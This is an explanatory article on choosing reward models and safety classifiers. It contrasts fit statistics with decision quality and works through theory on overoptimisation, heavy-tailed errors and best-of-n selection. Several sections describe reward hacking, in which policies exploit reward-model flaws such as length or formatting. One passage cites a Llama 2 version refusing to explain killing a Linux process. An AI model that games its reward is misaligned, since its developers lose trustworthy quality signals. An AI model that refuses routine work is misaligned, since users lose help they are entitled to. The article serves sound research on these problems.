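# Choosing reward models and safety classifiers: predictive fit versus decision quality

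## Reward models, safety classifiers and how they are scored

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and one answer to it and returns a number, called a score. The score estimates how much people would prefer the answer or, in fields such as mathematics and programming, whether the answer is correct. A safety classifier takes a request to a chatbot, or the chatbot's reply, and returns a score for how harmful the text is. The surrounding system blocks or flags the text when the score passes a threshold. Companies that run large language models rely on both and, because every candidate model makes mistakes, must choose which kinds of mistakes to accept.

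Developers mostly choose a reward model or safety classifier by running each candidate on a fixed set of labelled examples and keeping the one whose scores best predict the labels. Measures of how well the scores predict the labels, such as accuracy, log loss and F1, are called *fit statistics*. Developers then use a reward model's scores to choose which answer a user sees or to guide another model's training, and a safety classifier's scores to decide which traffic to block. *Decision quality* is how good the outcomes of these uses are. Better fit usually helps a decision but doesn't guarantee a better one, because an error can count for much more or less in a decision than in a test.

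### How each model learns

Most reward models start as language models. *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) explains that engineers usually copy a language model, give it a final layer that outputs one number, and train it on human comparisons. For each comparison, a labeller reads a prompt and two answers and marks the better one, so each training example contains a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected answer.

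These labels are comparisons, while the model has to score one answer at a time. The Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952, connects the two. If $r(x,y)$ is the score of answer $y$ to prompt $x$, the probability that a labeller prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))}}$$

Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a response has a 50 per cent chance of being preferred if its score equals the other's, 73 per cent if it leads by 1 and 88 per cent if it leads by 2. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, derive the formula from a simple model of choice. Each option has a utility, which the chooser perceives with some random noise, and the chooser picks the option that looks best at that moment. With two options and noise that follows a Gumbel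 distribution, the result is Bradley-Terry. The standard version assumes that all labellers are equally reliable, which they are not, and some researchers add a coefficient for each labeller's precision.

Training searches for the parameters $\theta$ that make the labellers' actual choices most probable under the formula. In practice the optimiser minimises the average, over all trios, of

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \log\left(1+e^{\,r_\theta(x,y_{\text{rejected}})-r_\theta(x,y_{\text{chosen}})}\right)$$

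A pair contributes a loss of 0.13 if the chosen answer scores 2 points higher than the rejected one, 0.69 if they tie, and 2.13 if the chosen answer scores 2 points lower. The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding 5 to the score of every answer to one prompt doesn't change it, and the scores of answers to different prompts need not be comparable.

Safety classifiers learn from single labelled texts instead of pairs. For *Llama Guard*, Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) had Meta's in-house testers label 13,997 prompts, each with a response, as safe or unsafe, using six categories of harm such as criminal planning. They then fine-tuned a small language model on three quarters of the data. The model's first word is "safe" or "unsafe", and the probability it assigns to that word is the score. It classifies requests and responses separately, with a different instruction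 for each. Other classifiers, including those in *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026), have a classification layer that ends in a sigmoid, a function that maps any number to the range from 0 to 1.

### Three uses of a score

The language model that writes the answers is called the *policy*. The simplest use of a reward model is *best-of-n* sampling, which leaves the policy unchanged. The system draws n answers to a prompt, scores them all and keeps the one with the highest score. *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (2024) proves that the kept answer beats a fresh single answer in n/(n+1) of comparisons, or 80 per cent for n = 4, when the comparison uses the same reward as the selection.

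Selection shifts the distribution of answers that users see, and researchers measure the shift by KL divergence. For a new policy $\pi$ and a starting policy $\pi_0$, the KL divergence is the average of $\log(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_0(y \mid x))$ over answers drawn from $\pi$, and it is zero when the two policies are identical. Best-of-n has a KL divergence of at most $\log n - (n-1)/n$. This bound is 0.64 for 4 answers and 3.17 for 64, so best-of-n stays fairly close to the starting policy.

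A reward model can also train the policy, in a process called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, write the quantity that training tries to maximise, averaged over prompts, as

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\left[r(x,y)\right]-\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\left(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_0(\cdot\mid x)\right)$$

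The coefficient $\lambda$ sets how strongly training penalises moving away from the starting policy. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the best-known algorithm for this training, samples answers from the current policy, scores them, and adjusts the policy to make answers with better-than-expected scores more probable, while limiting the size of each step. This training can optimise against the reward model much more strongly than best-of-n does. Past some point the score may keep rising while real quality falls, which researchers call overoptimisation.

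Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the separate reward model and trains the policy directly on chosen and rejected answers. The trained policy defines an implicit reward, $\beta\log(\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_0(y\mid x))$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels in comparisons between two answers to the same prompt, so a chat model trained by DPO can also serve as a reward model.

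A safety classifier scores each item, and the system blocks whatever scores above a threshold $t$ set by the operator. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026) tests a setup in which the classifier screens queries before they reach the language model. Queries it flags as unsafe get a stock refusal, and the rest pass through. Some systems have more than two outcomes. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a developer's paper on its own classifier, suggests blocking a high-confidence cyber-abuse prompt automatically and sending a less certain request for regulated advice to a larger classifier or a human reviewer. One option in *Beyond Red-Teaming* is to set $t$ at the lowest score of any known harmful item. This misses nothing in the known set, but it also blocks every harmless item that scores above $t$.

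### Fit statistics

For reward models the usual fit statistic is *pairwise accuracy*, the share of answer pairs that the model ranks in the same order as the labels. Over N labelled pairs,

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\left[r(x_i,y_i^{\text{chosen}})>r(x_i,y_i^{\text{rejected}})\right]$$

where the bracket counts 1 if the inequality holds and 0 if it does not. Guessing gives 50 per cent. The practical ceiling often lies far below 100, because people disagree: Kaufmann and colleagues cite a project whose labellers, even after screening, agreed with one another 72.6 per cent of the time. A reward model with 70 per cent accuracy on labels like these may have little left to learn from them.

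Accuracy ignores margins, so a lead of 0.01 counts as much as a lead of 5. *Log loss* takes margins into account. For a reward model it is the training loss above, computed on held-out pairs. For a classifier that gives item $i$ a probability $p_i$ of being harmful, with label $y_i$ equal to 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless, it is

$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[y_i\log p_i+(1-y_i)\log(1-p_i)\right]$$

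Log loss penalizes a confident error far more than one made with low confidence. Multiplying all of a reward model's scores by ten can therefore change its log loss a great deal, even though its accuracy stays the same.

*Expected calibration error* (ECE) checks whether stated confidence matches the record. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) applies it to safety classifiers. The tester sorts N predictions into M bins by confidence, compares each bin's average confidence with the share of its predictions that were right, and averages the gaps:

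$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{N}\left|\text{acc}(B_m)-\text{conf}(B_m)\right|$$

If a tenth of all predictions are made with 90 per cent confidence but only 70 per cent of those are correct, that bin adds 0.02 to the expected calibration error (ECE). Good calibration alone is weak evidence that a classifier is useful. If 5 per cent of items are harmful, a classifier that labels every item safe with 95 per cent confidence has an ECE of zero but detects none of the harmful items.

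The remaining statistics for classifiers start from four counts at a given threshold: harmful items flagged (TP), harmless items flagged (FP), harmful items missed (FN) and harmless items passed (TN). Precision, TP/(TP+FP), is the share of flags that are right. Recall, TP/(TP+FN), is the share of harmful items caught, which is also the true positive rate. The false positive rate is FP/(FP+TN). *F1* combines precision and recall:

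$$F_1=\frac{2\times\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}=\frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+FP+FN}$$

*DreamGuard* (2026) applies the same formula to whole runs of an AI agent, counting a run as flagged if any step triggers an intervention. The formula excludes harmless items that pass correctly and gives misses and false flags equal weight in the denominator, regardless of their practical consequences.

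*Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026), for example, compares LlamaGuard3-8B with GradSafe. LlamaGuard3-8B has precision of 95.2 per cent and recall of 80.0, for an F1 of 87.0. GradSafe has precision of 88.6 and recall of 93.5, for an F1 of 91.0. GradSafe's F1 is higher, but more than 11 per cent of its flags fall on harmless prompts, against fewer than 5 per cent for LlamaGuard3-8B. An operator whose customers resent false blocks might reasonably choose LlamaGuard3-8B.

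*AUROC* avoids choosing a threshold. Sliding the threshold from high to low traces a curve of true positive rate against false positive rate, and AUROC is the area under that curve. It equals the chance that a random harmful item outscores a random harmless one, with ties counting half:

$$\text{AUROC}=P(s_{\text{harmful}}>s_{\text{harmless}})+\tfrac{1}{2}P(s_{\text{harmful}}=s_{\text{harmless}})$$

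AUROC is a kind of pairwise accuracy, computed over pairs of one harmful and one harmless item. It averages over all thresholds, including many that no operator would use, whereas a deployed classifier uses a single threshold. The true and false positive rates at that threshold are its *operating point*.

Many papers report the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) instead. Inan and colleagues chose it because it concentrates on the unsafe class. Their results also show that a fit statistic depends heavily on the test set. Llama Guard scored 0.945 on prompts from Meta's own data and 0.626 on ToxicChat, a public set of real user conversations. *TWGuard* (2026), a study of a classifier adapted to one local linguistic context, adds the false positive rate because false alarms in the field had annoyed users and raised maintenance costs. F1 is still the main metric, however. *UniGuard*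 (2026), for example, compares current open classifiers, including Qwen3Guard and Llama Guard 3, on F1 and calibration.

### Measures of decision quality

In best-of-n, *regret* is the true value of the best answer in the sample minus the true value of the answer the reward model picked.

For a trained policy the comparison has to be with the best policy that training could have reached. Write $J(\pi)$ for the average true reward of a policy's answers. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, consider all policies within a KL divergence of $\lambda$ from the start (here a limit, no longer a price) and define

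$$\text{regret}(\pi)=\frac{\max_{\pi'}J(\pi')-J(\pi)}{\max_{\pi'}J(\pi')-\min_{\pi'}J(\pi')}$$

with the maximum and minimum taken inside that limit. Zero is the best attainable result and 1 the worst. Nobody can compute this for a real language model, since the best policy within the limit is unknown and KL divergence is hard to hold at a chosen value. Wen and colleagues therefore train two policies from the same start with identical settings. One maximises the reward model under test, whose score is the *proxy reward*. The other maximises the *gold reward*, the reward that the experiment treats as the truth. They then report

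$$\frac{J(\pi_{\text{proxy}})-J(\pi_{\text{start}})}{J(\pi_{\text{gold}})-J(\pi_{\text{start}})}$$

Wen and colleagues call this ratio the "normalised drop ratio" and use it to estimate regret, although higher values are better. A value of 1 means that nothing was lost, 0 means that training achieved nothing, and a negative value means that training did harm. So when they write that accuracy is "positively related to policy regret", they mean that more accurate reward models went with better policies.

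No one can write down the reward function of actual people, so these experiments use a separate reward model as the gold reward. The ratio therefore measures loss relative to that model, whose scores people might not agree with. Training a policy just to grade a reward model also takes a lot of compute, and if the policy turns out badly, the result alone does not show whether the flaw is in the reward model or the training.

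For a safety classifier, decision quality is the expected cost per item of traffic. Let $b$ be the base rate, the share of traffic that is harmful, let $c_{\text{miss}}$ be the cost of letting a harmful item through, and let $c_{\text{block}}$ be the cost of blocking a harmless one. At threshold $t$,

$$\text{cost}(t)=b\,c_{\text{miss}}\left(1-\text{TPR}(t)\right)+(1-b)\,c_{\text{block}}\,\text{FPR}(t)$$

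where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. AUROC contains neither the base rate nor the costs. F1 does depend on the base rate, but on that of the test set, and Llama Guard's labelled prompts were about 48 per cent unsafe.

### Four answers and two reward models

Suppose a policy produces four answers to a prompt, each equally often, and their true values are 10, 6, 5 and 0. From best to worst, reward model A ranks them 6, 10, 5, 0, swapping the top two. Reward model B ranks them 10, 0, 6, 5, putting the worthless answer second. A orders five of the six possible pairs correctly, an accuracy of 83 per cent, while B orders four correctly, or 67 per cent. A would therefore place well above B on a leaderboard that ranks models by accuracy.

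When each model picks from all four answers, A selects the one worth 6, which is 4 less than the best. B selects the best answer, worth 10, because both of its errors are among the lower-ranked answers and don't affect its choice.

The conclusion depends on how many answers the system offers. If it offers a random subset of the four, the average losses are as follows.

| Answers on offer | Average loss with A | Average loss with B |
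|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.67 | 1.83 |
| 3 | 2.00 | 1.50 |
| 4 | 4.00 | 0.00 |

When a model chooses between two answers, every pair comes up equally often, as in the accuracy test, and the more accurate model does better. As the number of answers grows, the decision depends increasingly on the top of the ranking.

The same numbers give the training measures. The starting policy earns 5.25 on average. Suppose training runs until the policy always gives the answer its reward model ranks first, and the KL limit is loose enough to allow this. The policy trained on A then earns 6, so its regret is (10 − 6)/(10 − 0) = 0.4 and its normalised ratio is (6 − 5.25)/(10 − 5.25) = 0.16. The policy trained on B has a regret of 0 and a ratio of 1.

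### Where the question comes from

Researchers met this problem before chatbots, in model-based reinforcement learning. An agent learns a dynamics model, which predicts how its surroundings will respond to an action, and then uses the predictions to plan. Engineers trained the dynamics model to predict accurately and assumed that good control would follow. Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) tested this assumption in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* on two simulated tasks, with 1,000 trained models for balancing a pole on a cart and 2,400 for making a two-legged figure run. They measured each model's likelihood, the probability it gave to what actually happened next. Models with higher likelihood on data from expert runs tended to earn more reward, but there was no clear trend when likelihood was measured on data covering the whole range of possible situations.

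They also deliberately broke the link between likelihood and reward. They took a pole-balancing model that earned a reward of 176 and altered only its last layer, about 1 per cent of its parameters, to lower the reward without lowering the likelihood. The reward fell to 98, while the likelihood slightly improved. This shows that a model can predict just as well and earn much less, but it does not show how often ordinary training produces such a model. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives a more everyday case. A model of limited capacity that predicts video frames may use that capacity on the background, which fills most of the pixels, and neglect the small moving objects that matter for control. *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) sorts the many proposed remedies into a taxonomy.

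Lambert and Calandra (2023), in *The Alignment Ceiling*, applied the idea to RLHF. They argued that reward model training, policy training and evaluation of the finished chatbot are not numerically linked, although developers assume that progress in one means progress in the next. As a symptom, they cited a version of Llama 2 that refused to explain how to "kill" a Linux process, a routine computing task. The position paper offers no new measurements, but it noted that reward models typically peaked at 60 to 75 per cent accuracy on held-out preferences and that few people had studied what made up the rest.

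*RewardBench*, the first public benchmark for reward models, appeared in 2024. Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues assembled about 3,000 prompts, each with a chosen and a rejected answer, covering chat, difficult chat, safety and reasoning. Where possible, they picked pairs with a checkable reason for the preference, such as a bug or a false statement. A model scores a win when it rates the chosen answer above the rejected one. They ranked more than 80 models, including many trained by DPO, and added older preference test sets at half weight. The best model, ArmoRM, scored 89.0 overall. Starling-RM-34B scored 81.4 overall, but its results varied widely, from 96.9 per cent on ordinary chat to 57.2 per cent on difficult chat, which is slightly better than guessing.

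Other benchmarks followed the same plan, some with harder formats. In most of *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), the reward model must pick the one right answer out of four. Razin and colleagues wrote in 2025 that reward-model benchmarks focused mostly on accuracy.

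## Why a better fit can lead to a worse decision

Ranking reward models by accuracy, as most benchmarks do, works well if their errors behave like random noise. The math for that case is short and shows which assumptions must fail before a more accurate reward model can lead to worse decisions.

### When the more accurate model decides better

Suppose that an answer's proxy reward equals its true reward plus noise, that the noise is independent of the true reward, and that both follow normal distributions. Over the answers that a policy gives to one prompt, let the true reward have variance $\sigma_R^2$ and the noise variance $\sigma_Z^2$. The correlation $\rho$ between proxy and true reward then satisfies

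$$\rho^2=\frac{\sigma_R^2}{\sigma_R^2+\sigma_Z^2}$$

Pairwise accuracy depends only on $\rho$. Draw two answers at random, and let $U$ be the difference between their true rewards, rescaled to a variance of 1. The difference between their proxy rewards, rescaled in the same way, equals $\rho U+\sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,W$, where $W$ is an independent standard normal variable. The point $(U,W)$ is equally likely to lie in any direction from the origin. The two differences have opposite signs only when the point lies in one of two opposite wedges, each with an angle of $\arccos\rho$. The reward model therefore misorders a share $\arccos(\rho)/\pi$ of pairs, which gives

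$$\text{accuracy}=\frac{1}{2}+\frac{\arcsin\rho}{\pi}$$

The correlation also determines how much of the gain from selection is real. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) proves that if both rewards have a mean of zero, answers with a proxy reward of $c$ have an average true reward of $\rho^2c$. When $\rho^2$ is 0.5, answers that score 2 points above average are really 1 point better than average. The other point is noise, because a very high score is usually partly luck. This is the mildest form of Goodhart's law, the adage that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". The paper calls this effect regressional Goodhart, a term from an earlier taxonomy by Manheim and Garrabrant.

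The table gives the results for three levels of accuracy. The last two columns show the true gain from best-of-n, in standard deviations of the true reward.

| Pairwise accuracy | $\rho$ | Share of proxy gain that is real | True gain, n = 16 | True gain, n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 67% | 0.50 | 25% | 0.88 | 1.62 |
| 75% | 0.71 | 50% | 1.25 | 2.29 |
| 90% | 0.95 | 90% | 1.68 | 3.08 |

A perfect reward model would gain 1.77 when selecting from 16 answers and 3.24 when selecting from 1,000. An imperfect one gains $\rho$ times as much. At 75 per cent accuracy, half of the apparent gain is illusory, but selection still achieves 71 per cent of a perfect model's gain.

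Under these assumptions, the more accurate model leads to better choices at every n, and drawing more answers never makes the result worse. Wen and colleagues derived an expected link between accuracy and overoptimisation from the same assumptions, but in their experiments reward models of similar accuracy behaved quite differently. Accuracy and decision quality can diverge only when errors depend on the quality of the answer, have heavier tails than a normal distribution, or grow as the policy changes. A separate problem is that training slows when scores barely vary across a policy's answers.

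### Rare errors with top scores

Suppose one answer in 1,000 is bad and the reward model gives every bad answer its highest score, perhaps because it overrates an unusual format. About 0.2 per cent of random pairs contain a bad answer, so the flaw lowers pairwise accuracy by at most about 0.2 percentage points. But best-of-n picks a bad answer whenever the sample contains one, which happens with probability $1-0.999^n$. That is 1.6 per cent for n = 16, 9.5 per cent for n = 100 and 63 per cent for n = 1,000.

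If the 90 per cent model in the table had this flaw, and the bad answers were worth as much as the policy's average answer, its true gain at n = 16 would fall only from 1.68 to about 1.65. It would still be a better choice than the 75 per cent model, which doesn't have the flaw. At n = 1,000, its gain would fall from 3.08 to about 1.13, roughly half of what the 75 per cent model achieves. The flawed model would still be more accurate, at 89.9 per cent against 75. A test set of 3,000 pairs sampled from this policy would contain only about six bad answers.

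Selection can go wrong in a similar way without any freak answers. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) considers tasks whose answers are either correct or wrong. The scores of correct answers follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu_c$ and standard deviation $\sigma_c$, and those of wrong answers follow one with $\mu_w$ and $\sigma_w$. Drawing two answers instead of one helps if $\mu_c>\mu_w$. As n grows, however, the winning score comes from ever further out in the tail, where the group with the wider spread dominates. If wrong answers have the wider spread, accuracy on the task first rises and then falls, with a turnover at roughly

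$$n^\star=\exp\left(\frac{(\mu_c-\mu_w)^2}{2(\sigma_w-\sigma_c)^2}\right)$$

This value is roughly the number of answers at which the highest-scoring wrong answer scores as high as the highest-scoring correct one, and the exact best n may differ. It can still distinguish two reward models with similar test accuracy. In this example, the scores of correct answers have a standard deviation of 1 under both models. Under the first model, wrong answers score 1 point lower on average, with a standard deviation of 1.25. It ranks a correct answer above a wrong one 73 per cent of the time, and its turnover comes at about 3,000 answers. Under the second, wrong answers score 1.2 points lower on average, with a standard deviation of 1.5. It ranks the correct answer higher 75 per cent of the time, but its turnover comes at about 18 answers. An operator who draws hundreds of answers per prompt should therefore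 prefer the first model, even though it is slightly less accurate.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, obtain a related result for training. They assume that the true rewards of the starting policy's answers spread evenly from 0 to 1, and that the proxy only rearranges these values among the answers. Training with a KL penalty of $\lambda$ multiplies the probability of an answer with proxy reward $u$ by a factor proportional to $e^{u/\lambda}$. If $g(u)$ is the true reward of the answers with proxy reward $u$, the trained policy's average true reward is

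$$\frac{\int_0^1 g(u)\,e^{u/\lambda}\,du}{\lambda\left(e^{1/\lambda}-1\right)}$$

The exponential makes errors on answers with high proxy rewards matter far more than errors on answers with low ones. With $\lambda=0.1$, the trained policy draws 63 per cent of its answers from the top tenth of proxy rewards and less than 0.01 per cent from the bottom tenth.

Two extreme reward models show what this does to accuracy as a guide. One reverses the order of the better half of the answers and ranks everything else correctly, while the other does the same to the worse half. Each misorders only the pairs that lie wholly within its reversed half, which are a quarter of all pairs, so both have an accuracy of exactly 75 per cent. The formula gives these average true rewards as training moves further from the start:

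| KL divergence | Better half reversed | Worse half reversed | Perfect model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| 1.3 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 3.6 | 0.51 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The policy trained on the first model improves a little and then loses nearly all its gain, while the policy trained on the second does almost as well as one trained on the true reward. Zhang and colleagues also find that a model that ranks only the top 10 per cent correctly comes close to the best attainable result at moderate KL divergence.

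They then tested the idea with rubrics, which are lists of weighted criteria that a language model uses to grade answers. When they refined the rubrics by comparing two excellent answers per prompt, the trained policy won 36.8 per cent of comparisons against a stronger model on general prompts, versus 33.5 per cent when they used two merely good answers. The difference is modest but in the predicted direction, and their two domain-specific tests, in health and finance, showed the same direction.

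### Heavy-tailed errors

Very large errors are extremely rare under a normal distribution. They are more common under a heavy-tailed distribution, where the probability of an error exceeding $x$, written $\bar F(x)$, shrinks more slowly than any exponential. Formally, $e^{tx}\bar F(x)$ grows without limit as $x$ grows, for every $t>0$. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) examines how heavy-tailed errors affect the KL penalty, which developers use to keep a policy close to answers that the reward model can score reliably.

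When the proxy reward equals the true reward plus a heavy-tailed error, a KL penalty may offer no protection. For any target proxy score, however high, and any KL divergence above zero, however small, there is provably a policy that reaches the target within that divergence. If the true reward has a light tail, that policy's true reward can be no better than it was at the start.

The construction is simple. Choose a very high score $t$ and raise the total probability of all answers that score above it to $c/t$. These answers add at least about $c$ to the average score, at a KL cost of roughly

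$$\frac{c}{t}\log\frac{c/t}{\bar F(t)}$$

Suppose $c=10$ and $t=10{,}000$, so that the new policy gives an answer scoring above $t$ once in 1,000 times. If the tail is heavy, with $\bar F(t)=t^{-3}$, the KL divergence from the original policy is about 0.02, compared with 0.64 for best-of-4. If the tail is exponential, with $\bar F(t)=e^{-t}$, the divergence is about 10. In the heavy-tailed case, the divergence goes to zero as $t$ grows, even though the average score doesn't fall.

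When the tails are light, a bounded KL divergence allows only a bounded gain in score. If the error is also independent of the true reward, and the true reward has no upper limit, relaxing the penalty lets the true reward rise without limit. Kwa and colleagues prove similar results for a policy that accepts any answer scoring above a threshold. As the threshold rises, answers keep improving if the error is light-tailed and independent, but sufficiently heavy-tailed error returns the average true reward to its starting value.

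These theorems show that bad policies exist, but not that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues think ordinary training with a fixed penalty is more likely to raise both the KL divergence and the score, which leaves room for real improvement. They think failure is more likely when engineers cap the KL divergence, because a policy can then raise its score within the cap by making rare exploits more extreme.

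Their measurements suggest that the errors of current reward models are light-tailed, meaning that extreme errors are very rare. They scored 16,000 texts from Llama 7B-chat with Starling 7B-alpha, an open reward model, and found a roughly normal distribution. They also searched for token sequences that would earn extreme scores. A policy that used the best of these sequences 1 per cent of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 from Llama and gain only about 0.02 in average score. But the search covered a tiny part of the possible sequences, and light-tailed scores are only indirect evidence of light-tailed errors.

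Light tails are also not enough if the error depends on the true reward. In one counterexample from Kwa and colleagues, the true reward is normal with a variance of 1. Answers within 1 point of the average get a normal error with a variance of 4, and all other answers get none. The error averages zero at every level of true reward, but as the acceptance threshold rises, the average true reward of the accepted answers goes back to zero, because nearly all the top scores belong to mediocre answers with large errors. Kwa and colleagues suspect that dependence of this general kind, rather than heavy tails, explains why overoptimisation occurs in practice.

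In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) call Goodhart's law weak when optimising the measure further does nothing for the goal, and strong when it damages the goal. They prove that which one applies depends on how heavy-tailed the discrepancy between the measure and the goal is. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) drops the assumption that this discrepancy is independent of the goal. It gives a case in which a heavy-tailed discrepancy drives the goal to zero, and does so faster when the tail is somewhat lighter. The weight of the tail alone is therefore not a reliable measure of danger.

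### Answers that the test rarely contains

A fit statistic averages errors over the answers in the test set, while selection and training favour answers that may be rare in that set. *CriticHack* (2026), a study of learned rewards for robots, cites Fluri and colleagues for the point that low prediction error does not guarantee low regret after optimisation. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) shows how the gap between prediction error and regret depends on the starting policy.

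Let $\varepsilon$ be the reward model's root-mean-square error on answers from the starting policy $\pi_0$. For another policy $\pi$, Huang and colleagues define the coverage coefficient

$$C(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}\right]$$

It equals 1 for the starting policy itself and $1/p$ for a policy that always gives one answer whose starting probability was $p$. A large value means that the starting policy rarely produces what $\pi$ produces. The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality then limits the average error under the new policy:

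$$\left|\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\hat r(x,y)-r^*(x,y)\right]\right|\le\varepsilon\sqrt{C(\pi)}$$

where $\hat r$ is the proxy reward and $r^*$ the true reward. A positive result follows. If the policy $\hat\pi$ earns at least as much proxy reward as a target policy $\pi^*$, its true reward falls short of the target's by at most $\varepsilon\left(\sqrt{C(\hat\pi)}+\sqrt{C(\pi^*)}\right)$. A small enough prediction error therefore does guarantee low regret.

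The required error can be very small. Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1 and both policies give answers that the starting policy gives once in 1,600 times. To guarantee a shortfall of at most 0.1, the root-mean-square error must be no more than 0.00125. Huang and colleagues prove that no method of choosing answers can avoid this dependence on coverage. For any method, some combination of true reward and reward model, within the stated error, makes the shortfall at least $\frac{1}{4}\varepsilon\sqrt{C(\pi^*)}$. With a coverage coefficient of 1,600 and an error of 0.025, this lower bound is a quarter of the reward scale. This is a worst case, and they note that mean squared error may not be the tightest measure of a reward model's faults.

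For best-of-n, the coefficient is at most $n^2/(2n-1)$, or about n/2. If the reward model in the earlier example overrates the one bad answer in 1,000 by 1 point and makes no other errors, its root-mean-square error is 0.032, which would look excellent in a test. Under the inequality, the average score of the chosen answers at n = 1,000 can exceed their true reward by at most 0.71, and the actual excess is 0.63.

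Huang and colleagues prove that best-of-n with a well-chosen n can match the best possible guarantee if the starting policy covers good answers very evenly, but that its performance deteriorates once n passes a threshold. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the share of correct best-of-n answers first rose and then fell as n grew, although the reward model's scores stayed high.

How well a reward model predicts can also change during training. Gao and colleagues give the example of training data in which longer answers were always better. The reward model may learn that longer is better however long the answer, and the policy will then produce answers far longer than any in those data. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) describes such a reward as a true part plus a spurious part. If the two parts are related differently in deployment than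 in the preference data, training can lower the share of acceptable answers even though the reward looked predictive beforehand. Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, list length, Markdown formatting and emojis among the features that policies exploit, and argue that a fixed reward model's errors grow as the policy moves away from its training data.

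### The scaling laws of 2022

Gao and colleagues were the first to measure overoptimisation carefully. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the gold reward and labelled the higher-scoring answer in each of 100,000 pairs as better. They held back a tenth of the pairs for testing and used the rest to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a GPT-3 policy with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy, by best-of-n and by PPO, and recorded the gold reward during optimisation.

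The gold reward rose and then fell. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and gold reward set to zero at the start, these curves fitted the results:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d)\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

The coefficient $\alpha$ determines the early gain and $\beta$ the later loss, and each method has its own values for them. For best-of-n, the gold reward peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$, where it equals $\alpha^2/4\beta$. If $\alpha$ were 1 and $\beta$ were 0.2, the gold reward would peak at 1.25, at a KL divergence of 6.25, which corresponds to sampling about 1,400 answers. For PPO, the gold reward peaks at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$.

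Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data on up to 1,000 answers and then tested it on up to 60,000, where it still predicted well. The PPO formula is less certain. It has an infinite slope at the origin, which cannot be right, but the alternatives they tried fitted worse.

Results for individual prompts vary a good deal around the averages. For a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water, a small reward model picked "A sponge" from 10 answers, with a gold reward of 0.48. From 100 answers, it picked a description of a tornado, which had a much higher proxy reward but a gold reward of −0.34. From 30,000, it picked a definition of a pothole, with a gold reward of 0.55.

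Larger reward models did better, with $\beta$ falling smoothly as parameter count grew. More data also helped, though less predictably. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size barely beat guessing, and making four passes over the same data did not help. A larger, 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from optimisation but peaked at almost the same KL divergence. A KL penalty acted like stopping training early and did not raise the gold reward attainable at a given divergence, although Gao and colleagues warned that this could depend on their settings.

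One of their results supports choosing by fit. They hypothesised that two reward models with the same log loss on held-out pairs would withstand optimisation equally well, whatever mix of model size and data produced that loss, and they found weak evidence for this using best-of-1,000 sampling. But all of these reward models shared an architecture and a source of labels, which may have made them err in similar ways, so the result is a poor guide to choosing between reward models from different developers.

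The fall in gold reward is also evidence against purely normal noise, because true reward would then always rise with the proxy. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to extremal Goodhart, in which the proxy stops tracking quality among answers unlike its training data. They did not test that explanation directly, and their gold reward also came from a model rather than from human judgement.

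### What later work has confirmed and changed

Later researchers have repeatedly found the same rise and fall in true reward, even with direct methods such as DPO. It is less clear whether this must always happen. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports a finding that it is inevitable for a broad class of best-of-n and similar methods. But the true reward never falls when the noise is independent and normal, and in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* it falls only if wrong answers have a wider spread of scores than right ones. Any claim that the fall is inevitable must therefore rest on assumptions about the errors. Combining several reward models in an ensemble can reduce the damage.

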